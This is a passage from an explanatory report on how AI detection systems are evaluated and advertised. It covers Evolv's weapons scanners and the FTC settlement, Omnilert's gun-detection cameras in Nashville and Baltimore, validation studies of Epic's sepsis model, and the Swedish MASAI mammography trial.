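The gain is large if the figures are right. If a share p of drones reach the target independently of one another, the number needed for a 90% chance that at least one gets there is

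n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

This comes to 15 drones at 15% and two at 75%. It would probably take more than 15 of the unguided drones, because one jammer can stop many of them at once.

But a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it. The software may steer towards the middle of a tank, whereas a skilled pilot would aim for a hatch or the engine. If pilots destroy 60% of the targets they reach and the software destroys 30%, the share of drones that destroy a target would rise from 9% to 22.5%, a 2.5-fold increase instead of a fivefold one.

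The figure also doesn't cover finding the target or deciding whether it is the right one, since the pilot has already done both. Success with small drones on a short final approach doesn't show that an Altius can fly a long route under jamming, or that Lattice can command 30 boats. The comparison may also overstate the software's effect if the guided drones had better radios or more experienced pilots. In a fair trial, the same pilots would fly the same drones, with the guidance switched on for a random half of the flights.

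## Evolv's weapons scanners and cameras that look for guns

The US armed forces can test a drone on their own range before they buy more, but a school district buying weapons scanners usually has to rely on the seller's description. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In a brochure for schools, Evolv (2025) says it screens about 850,000 students a day in more than 1,300 school buildings. For years the company advertised that its scanners could find all weapons, although a test it had paid for found that they missed many large knives. In 2024 the US government sued Evolv over its advertising.

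### How the scanners differ from metal detectors

An ordinary walk-through metal detector gives off a changing magnetic field, which creates small electric currents in any metal that passes through. Those currents produce a second, weaker magnetic field, and the machine sounds an alarm if that field is strong enough. It reacts to keys as well as knives, so people have to empty their pockets.

Evolv's main scanner, Evolv Express, also detects metal, but people can keep their phones and keys on them. Software compares the signal from each person with patterns from known weapons, and a tablet shows the guard where to search. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* quotes Peter George, then chief executive, as saying in 2021 that Evolv had these patterns "for all the weapons that are out there". The company promised "Weapons-Free Zones" on its home page.

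Customers can change the scanner's sensitivity. At a high setting, it reacts to anything that slightly resembles a weapon, so it finds more knives but also stops more people with laptops. Better software could reduce both missed weapons and false alarms, but changing the setting reduces one only by increasing the other.

EFF, a digital-rights group, says Evolv's scanners cost about five times as much as metal detectors. They are worth the extra money if they find as many weapons with fewer false alarms, or save enough time and staff.

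### The test that Evolv cited

In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published a report on Evolv Express. Evaluators had tried the scanner in Columbus, Ohio, the previous October and scored it from zero to three on a list of requirements, with an average of 2.84. Evolv described the report as validation by a "fully independent third party", and George quoted the score to investors.

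There was also a private version, which Evolv controlled. IPVM, a security-equipment research firm, obtained it through a public-records request and shared it with the BBC. In it, the scanner scored only 1.3 out of 3 on large knives, having missed 42% of them in 24 walk-throughs (presumably ten misses). With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, at 95% confidence, and even 22% is far too high for a scanner that supposedly detects all weapons.

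IPVM found other results that the public report left out. The scanner detected 53% of the knives in the test and none of certain types. It detected 92% of very small pistols, which IPVM says an ordinary metal detector would find almost every time. One evaluator also noted that the scanner could not detect metals without iron, such as aluminium and lead.

The public report hid the knife result by averaging eight weapons tests into a single score of 2.7. If the knife score of 1.3 was one of the eight, the other seven must have averaged 2.9, so a scanner that scored zero on knives would still have received about 2.5. In the overall score, detecting knives counted no more than displaying a red icon when the tablet lost its connection. The evaluators did not test laptops or umbrellas, which often cause false alarms.

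IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes how Evolv influenced the report. The company drafted the scoring criteria and paid for the test, which cost about $20,000 according to two people familiar with it. The report went through at least 14 drafts. Evolv employees used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". They also changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar items will cause false alerts. The public version also omitted the evaluators' recommendation of full transparency towards potential customers.

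Evolv did not dispute the private results. It said that publishing them would give attackers a blueprint, that customers could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and that it had never asked for changes to the scores. But IPVM's emails show that Evolv's marketing chief had asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept the score and said that the tracked changes were only feedback and that the evaluators had approved every change to their comments. It also said that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this one as such.

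The security argument has some merit, and the BBC did not name the knives that got through. But Evolv could have disclosed that its scanner missed about four in ten large knives without saying which ones. It could also have stopped claiming to detect every weapon.

Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv later had to correct a February 2024 press release, which said a British government agency had tested its scanner. The agency does not do such testing. Evolv then said that a private firm, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner to the agency's standards. Metrix confirmed the tests but denied having validated anything.

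### Knives in schools and the government's complaint

The school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv's system for 13 schools for $3.7 million in the month that NCS4 published its report. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that on 31 October 2022 a student walked through the scanners at Proctor High School with a large knife and stabbed another student several times. Three more knives later turned up in other Utica schools, each because somebody had reported it. The district replaced the scanners at Proctor with ten metal detectors but could not afford to replace them in its other schools. Evolv changed "Weapons-Free Zones" on its website to "Safe Zones", and then to "Safer Zones".

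The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, cited the Utica stabbing in a November 2024 complaint against Evolv. It alleged that the company had misrepresented its scanners as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. It also disputed claims that the scanners were faster and more accurate than metal detectors, gave fewer false alarms and cut labour costs by 70%.

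According to the complaint, school officials raised the sensitivity after the stabbing and got a false alarm rate of 50%. If that means half of the students without weapons set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 students every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced a setting meant to find more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms, and that it might require more staff. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items, which made the process more like using a metal detector.

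The labour claim could matter more to a school than the price of the machine. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one Utah district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff to run the scanners. Over four years, the staff cost more than three times as much as the lease.

Evolv settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. A judge signed the agreed order on 5 December 2024. Under the order, which the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) reproduces, Evolv "neither admits nor denies" the allegations.

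The order permanently bars Evolv from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI. Evolv may still discuss these subjects if its claims are true and it already has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. EFF described the ban too broadly when it asked what the company had "left to sell" if it could no longer discuss them.

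The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. This applied only to schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, had bought fewer than 15 scanners, and had not first run a trial of at least 30 days. Schools that cancelled would owe nothing for the remaining years, but the order did not fine Evolv or require it to give refunds.

All five commissioners voted for the settlement, though they disagreed about the right to cancel. Commissioner Holyoak objected that the right rewrote existing contracts. Commissioner Ferguson thought it acceptable because Evolv could not keep profiting from contracts it had won by misrepresentation.

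SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* reports Evolv's reply that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and had looked only at past marketing. This is partly right, because the order lets Evolv keep selling the same scanner. But the FTC considered the marketing misleading because of how the scanner performed, citing a missed knife and alarms set off by binders and water bottles.

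### What New York's subway pilot could measure

New York City tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams had called the project a "Sputnik moment". Sommerfeldt's *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* reports that George had told investors in March 2024 that subways were not a good use for the product. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* summarises the four-sentence statement in which the police published their results. In 2,749 scans, the scanners gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns.

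If each knife caused one alarm, 12 of the 130 alarms (9.2%) were correct. Officers therefore stopped about ten people without weapons for each person with a knife. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that riders may carry, so the share of useful alarms could be lower. A low share is normal when weapons are rare, as the earlier base-rate example showed. But at the same false-alarm rate, scanning all 3 million daily subway riders would produce about 129,000 false alarms a day, too many to manage.

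The pilot could not show how many weapons the scanners missed. The police reported only what the alarms had turned up, and 2,619 scans had raised no alarm. If m of those riders had weapons, the scanner's sensitivity was

12 / (12 + m)

This is 100% if m is zero, 50% if m is 12, and 32% if m is 26 (about 1% of the riders who passed without an alarm). To estimate m, the police could have sent testers through with hidden weapons or searched a random sample of the riders who didn't set off an alarm.

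Finding no guns is also weak evidence that few riders carry them. Even if the scanners never missed a gun, finding none in 2,749 scans would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about one in 900 riders being armed, or more than 3,000 riders a day. The true number could be higher, because riders could refuse the scan and enter through another turnstile.

The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". A hedge fund that had invested in Evolv called the pilot a success and claimed that no guns had passed through, but these figures cannot confirm that.

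Donald Maye of IPVM thought the police had probably used a low sensitivity setting, since commuters carry so much metal. A field count by IPVM and S.T.O.P. (2024), a privacy group that campaigns against such surveillance, supports this. At five New York tourist venues and a bowling alley, Evolv scanners falsely flagged about one visitor in four, and as many as 54% on a rainy day. The subway's 4.3% false-alarm rate may therefore reflect the setting more than the scanner's quality, and a lower setting would also have missed more weapons.

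### The gun the cameras missed in Nashville

A scanner at the door can detect only weapons carried through it. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that looks for guns in the video from a school's existing security cameras. When the software detects a possible gun, it sends a picture, a short video and the camera's location to a person who checks them. The school can then call the police. The gun has to be visible, so the software can't detect one in a backpack.

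On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. The school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's gun-detection software, but it raised no alarm before the shooting. The district told CNN that the attacker was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible to them. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa quotes Fraser as saying that this was "not an issue of malfunction".

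After a wounded student, Antonyous Henin, sued Omnilert, the company told WPLN News in 2026 that officials had installed its software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria. That camera was pointing at another part of the room. It later detected guns that police officers had drawn, which Omnilert offered as proof that the software worked.

If this account is right, the recognition software at Antioch never received a picture of the attacker's gun, so it did not fail to recognise one. But the district needed to detect guns anywhere in the school. In a hypothetical case where the software recognises 95% of the guns it is shown, and an attacker's gun appears in front of a suitable camera 25% of the time, the whole system would detect about 24% of attackers. School staff could estimate how often a gun would appear in front of a suitable camera by walking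 through the building with a replica.

Adding cameras might not have prevented the shooting. In WFIN's *Nashville school district defends no metal detectors before school shooting*, Fraser says the attacker showed the gun only in a bathroom, where there were no cameras, and then for 30 seconds in the cafeteria. Fraser told CNN that Omnilert usually starts an emergency response within 20 seconds. Even perfect detection might have left about ten of those 30 seconds, too little time for the police to arrive, though they would have known where to go.

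Neither Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union nor Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, knew of data showing that gun-detection software prevents shootings. Marlow told CNN that such systems have "zero chance of actually preventing a school shooting", but that is too strong, since some attackers carry a visible gun towards a building from outside. The district believed that the software would have helped at Nashville's Covenant School, where an attacker killed six people in 2023.

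### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025 Omnilert's software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image, judged that it showed a gun and sent it to the school district.

According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 district safety staff and a police official had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed their guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the empty bag.

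Eleven minutes before the principal contacted the officer, the second human review caught an error that both the software and Omnilert's reviewers had made. But the principal had also received the alert and, according to the district, did not know it had been canceled. A district spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should contact the central security staff directly. In nearby Charles County, which also uses Omnilert, only the security team receives the alerts. Its director told the Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had had no false alarms.

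Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the image still looks like a gun to most people. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert would not release the picture, citing its privacy policy. The company and the district both said the technology had worked as intended. Neither intended an armed search of a boy with a bag of chips, but Omnilert's task was to forward possible guns to the district for a decision, and the district decided correctly before its procedures failed.

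Maryland's inspector general for education later examined the case. The Baltimore Banner reports that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. Some of the others may have involved toy guns or officers' own weapons, so not all were necessarily mistakes about harmless objects. The district has 7,000 cameras, so the total may be only about one alert per camera over two years, but it still gives staff many chances to mishandle an alert. Allen's family had suspected racial bias in the alert, but WMAR's *BCPS AI cleared of bias after chips bag triggers gun alert* reports that the inspector general found none.

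On 17 November 2026 Allen and three other students who were there sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. Police searched all four at gunpoint, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them (*Omnilert*). The students accuse Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and a ban on the software in the county until there are proper procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 600 schools using the technology.

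### Evolv's record since the settlement

Nashville's district began installing Evolv scanners at Antioch within about ten days of the shooting, less than two months after the FTC settlement. It has since put them in all its middle and high schools and has added Omnilert to more cameras. Other customers stayed with Evolv too. One school safety director told Cera and Koppelman (*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*) that the scanners had led to the confiscation of several guns on the first day. The director wanted to buy more.

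The Utah district that leases the scanners calls them an effective deterrent and says fewer weapons have come onto its campuses since it installed them. Students may well leave weapons at home if they expect a scan. But the district may be counting only the weapons it finds, and that number would also fall if students learned which knives get through.

In March 2025 a student at a school in Killeen, Texas, stabbed Serenity Baker to death with a small folding knife. KXXV reports that her father's lawsuit alleges that the school's Evolv scanner was not working at the time, and that Evolv had marketed it as a reliable safeguard against knives.

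Evolv's advertising is now more cautious. On its schools page in 2026, Evolv says its scanners are "designed to detect metallic weapons, especially firearms", and can distinguish them from "many" everyday items. It also reports that schools tagged more than 5,000 firearms and 3,000 knives in the first half of the year.

If those figures are right, the scanners have found many real weapons. About 850,000 students a day over 90 school days would make roughly 76 million scans, or one weapon found in about every 10,000 scans. At the subway pilot's false alarm rate, the scanners would also have raised about 3.3 million false alarms, or about 400 for each weapon. The false alarm rate in schools could be higher, because students carry laptops and binders. Evolv's totals don't show how many weapons the scanners missed.

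## A sepsis alarm in American hospitals and a breast-screening trial in Sweden

Hospitals can count a detector's misses more easily than schools with Evolv's scanners can, because missed illnesses tend to show up later in patients' records. Researchers have used such records to check two AI systems that advise doctors and nurses rather than patients. The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse at the University of Michigan's hospital than its developer had reported. A randomised trial with more than 100,000 women supported the main claims made for a program that helps Swedish radiologists look for breast cancer.

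### What Epic sold

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis looks like many other conditions, and a nurse with several patients can easily miss it.

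Epic Systems sells electronic health records, and 56% of American hospitals and health systems used its software in 2021. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The model combines about 50 items, such as blood tests, heart rate and medication orders, in a weighted sum. The software can alert a nurse or doctor when the score reaches a threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which was built into the records system they already had.

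Epic developed and tested its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model's information sheet listed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the model found about 10% more septic patients than an older checklist and raised alerts for 27% fewer patients.

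The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well a score ranks people. Choose at random one patient who developed sepsis, with score s₁, and one who did not, with score s₀. Then

AUC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. An AUC of 0.8 does not mean that the model finds 80% of cases or that 80% of its alarms are right. Both figures depend on the threshold, and the share of correct alarms also depends on the base rate.

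### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 admissions to Michigan's academic hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 admissions, or 18%. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

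Doctors had also treated most of the 843 in good time without the model's help, so the alarms for those patients added no new information. Only 183 of the 843, or one for every 38 patients flagged, had not received antibiotics promptly.

In April 2020, a few weeks after Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the pandemic may have changed the mix of patients, a case of distribution shift, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of staff. In ordinary times, too, the model was less accurate in the hospitals that most need a good alarm. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer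 or several illnesses at once.

### How the definition and the timing raise a score

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from a disagreement about what the model should predict. Sepsis has no single definitive test, so anyone scoring a model must first decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but that billing codes are imprecise and clinicians miss some cases. Under Epic's definition, a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would not count as a miss for the model.

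The model also used medication orders as inputs, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They tested the original model three times on 77,582 admissions to the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time using the highest score a patient had received up to a certain moment.

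| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model can thus look excellent, mediocre or useless on the same patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* described the AUC of 0.87 as meaning that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. This is wrong because an AUC doesn't measure the share of patients identified, and because many of the scores used to calculate it came after the patient already had sepsis.

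Length of stay alone could produce much of that 0.87. The typical patient with sepsis stayed 268 hours and the typical patient without it 86 hours, so the septic patient received about three times as many scores. Suppose the model had produced random numbers. The highest of the septic patient's numbers would beat the highest of the other patient's with probability 268 / (268 + 86), or 76%, because it comes from more draws. A random number generator would then have an AUC of about 0.76, the bottom of the range Epic advertised. (Epic did not say that it had counted scores this way.)

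The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 matters more to a doctor. In 85% of the sepsis cases, before the patient met the formal definition, staff had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all signs that they suspected sepsis. Predictions made "before sepsis" therefore often came after doctors suspected it. Some of the drop may be due to missing data, since the model has fewer test results early on, but an early warning system has to work with the data available at that stage.

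### Epic's reply and a trial in Cleveland

Epic told Jercich that the 2021 study had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said the study's low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

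The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and no threshold could have changed the AUC. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, because sepsis kills so many people that a hospital with enough staff might accept 38 checks for each neglected patient.

Epic could also cite a randomised trial of the original model at MetroHealth, a public-service hospital in Cleveland. The hospital randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care, either alone or with the sepsis warning shown to doctors and pharmacists in the patient's record. Barey told Siwicki that septic patients in the second group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, had shorter stays and lived longer. MetroHealth ended the trial early because the results were good, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect.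 The trial is still evidence that a mediocre alarm can help when a team has agreed in advance how to respond to it.

Epic's 2024 claim that the model had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% is weaker. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a study that used billing codes to identify sepsis patients and compared those treated before and after a hospital introduced the alert. If an alert makes staff record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if the alert saves nobody.

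### The revised model

The 2021 study tested an earlier version of Epic's product. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different method (a large set of decision trees) and can be retrained on a hospital's own patients. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that doctors from leading hospitals had helped choose the new definition.

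Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim held up outside its own data. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

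Most of the alarms were still false. With the threshold set to find 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine four to eight patients to find one case. At MetroHealth, which had the best AUC (0.92), 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. The figure was higher, 26%, at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85 but sepsis was more than three times as common.

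Comparing 0.63 with these new figures exaggerates the improvement, because the new studies included emergency patients who soon went home. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. Dutta and colleagues tested the revised model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. In about two thirds of the visits, the emergency department treated and discharged the patient, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a failing kidney.

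Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions for the same patients against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that sees an AUC of 0.94 in a brochure would need to ask which definition the seller used.

The alert burden looks worse when researchers count every prediction instead of one per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised model both ways, without local retraining, on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. With one score per patient, the AUC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for each true one. When each hourly prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false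 alerts for each true one. The per-patient count leaves out false alarms that occur days before a patient develops sepsis, but nurses still have to answer them.

Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. Local retraining might improve that result. Hospitals would benefit from testing the silencing rule and the model together, since both determine which alerts nurses receive.

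None of these three studies measured whether the revised model saves lives. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the revised model, and more than 100 were still using the original.

### The Swedish trial

In Sweden, as in most of Europe, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists are scarce, so a program that could safely replace some of the second readings would be valuable. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested such a program, Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

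*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

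The program also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images. Radiologists were told to look at the image unaided before turning the marks on, as a precaution against automation bias. But they could see the risk score from the start, and they were supposed to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
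| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists detected 29% more cancers per woman screened in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. They also did 44% fewer readings, though the time saved could be somewhat different if they spent longer on each examination when they had the program's marks to consider.

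### Why interval cancers matter

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some breast tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a program that found only those could have a high detection rate but would lead to needless operations. After the trial's interim results, commentators quoted by medwireNews (2023) asked whether some of the extra early-stage cancers were of this kind. The 2025 results are fairly reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade of non-invasive cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue).

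Interval cancers are a more direct test. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They include tumours that the radiologists missed and tumours that grew quickly afterwards, and they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The number of interval cancers should fall if the extra cancers that AI helps to find are dangerous, and stay the same if they are harmless.

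Interval cancers also show how many cases the detector missed, a figure that New York's subway pilot lacked. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Sensitivity was therefore 80.5% with AI (338 / (338 + 82)) and 73.8% without it (262 / (262 + 93)).

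The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. The researchers had designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. They had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the range, 18%, is just inside it. The trial therefore supports the claim that radiologists can do 44% fewer readings without missing many more cancers.

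The MASAI trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, although much of the publicity said so. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) put the 12% in its headline, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI-supported screening "reduces" later diagnoses by that amount. An expert panel correctly called the difference nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59) call for the same caution, because by the usual approximation the result is compatible with anything from half as many to 8% more.

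A 12% reduction is still the best single estimate, and it is plausible. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram, so even a perfect reader could not prevent most of them. But to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, a trial would need about 1,900 interval cancers. MASAI had 175, so such a trial would have to include more than a million women.

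The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but a harmless cancer found at screening also counts as a success. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so the control group probably had undiagnosed counterparts to many of the 65 extra cancers. Some of those will presumably turn up at later screenings, at a more advanced stage, and others might never cause trouble. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to study the women's next screening rounds, which should help show how many there are of each kind.

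### What a trial can find that old records cannot

Retrospective validation applies a model to records of patients whose outcomes are already known. It is quick and inexpensive. At Michigan it was enough to show that the sepsis model ranked patients poorly, but it cannot show how people would have responded to the model's output.

In an example from MASAI's own history, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women who had later developed interval cancers, to see whether it would have marked the tumour. Such a test can show that a program marks tumours radiologists missed. But a radiologist might dismiss the mark, and because every woman in the sample had cancer, the test can't measure how often the program raises false alarms. In the MASAI trial, radiologists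 used the program while making decisions about actual patients, and the comparison group shows what would have happened without it.

The evidence for the two systems differed in other ways too:

| | Epic's original figures | Michigan, 2021 | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The developer | University researchers | University and hospital researchers |
| What counted as a case | Billing codes, dated by the clinician's response | Federal criteria for sepsis | Cancers confirmed by pathology |
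| When they chose the main outcome | Not public | Not stated in the summary | In the trial's protocol |
| Did clinicians act on the output? | No, past records | No, past scores | Yes, in routine screening |
| What they published | A score on an information sheet | Missed cases and alerts | Protocol, interim and final results |

A sepsis model can be scored in dozens of defensible ways, so Epic and its critics both faced the temptation to pick the score that suited them. The Swedish researchers running MASAI guarded against this by naming interval cancers as their primary outcome in advance and basing the size of the trial on them. When the result for interval cancers was only non-inferior, they could not switch to the more flattering 29%.

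They also published results that did not help their case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recounts the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. The increase in detection narrowly failed to reach statistical significance, and the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. Transpara failed to process 342 examinations in the AI group. Those women got standard double reading, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group because a hospital that buys the program will have failures too. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for the trial, but one of Lång's co-authors on the 2021 paper worked at ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara.

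Some of the difference between the two cases comes from the diseases. A pathologist can examine a tumour under a microscope, whereas experts disagree about which patients have sepsis. A mammogram is also a fixed image, while a septic patient's condition changes by the hour and treatment changes the data. A trial as careful as MASAI would have been harder to run for sepsis, though MetroHealth did randomise patients in its trial.

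### How far the Swedish result reaches

MASAI took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine and one AI program. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. Less experienced readers might rely on the program more, and might benefit more from it or make more mistakes by following it. The researchers collected no information on race or ethnicity. The radiologists knew which group each examination belonged to, so those working with AI may have taken extra care because most images had no other human reader.

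How much work the program saves depends on the local system. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, the program has no second reading to remove. ScreenPoint had calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10. If another population or machine produced more high scores, radiologists would have to read more examinations twice.

The result also comes from version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update made almost no difference to the scoring of the cancers that matter most for this test.

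Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. They are not waiting for more trials, and Lång recommends continuous monitoring. The national screening programme makes that fairly easy, because each region can keep counting interval cancers.

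## Tesla's driver assistance and its demonstrations

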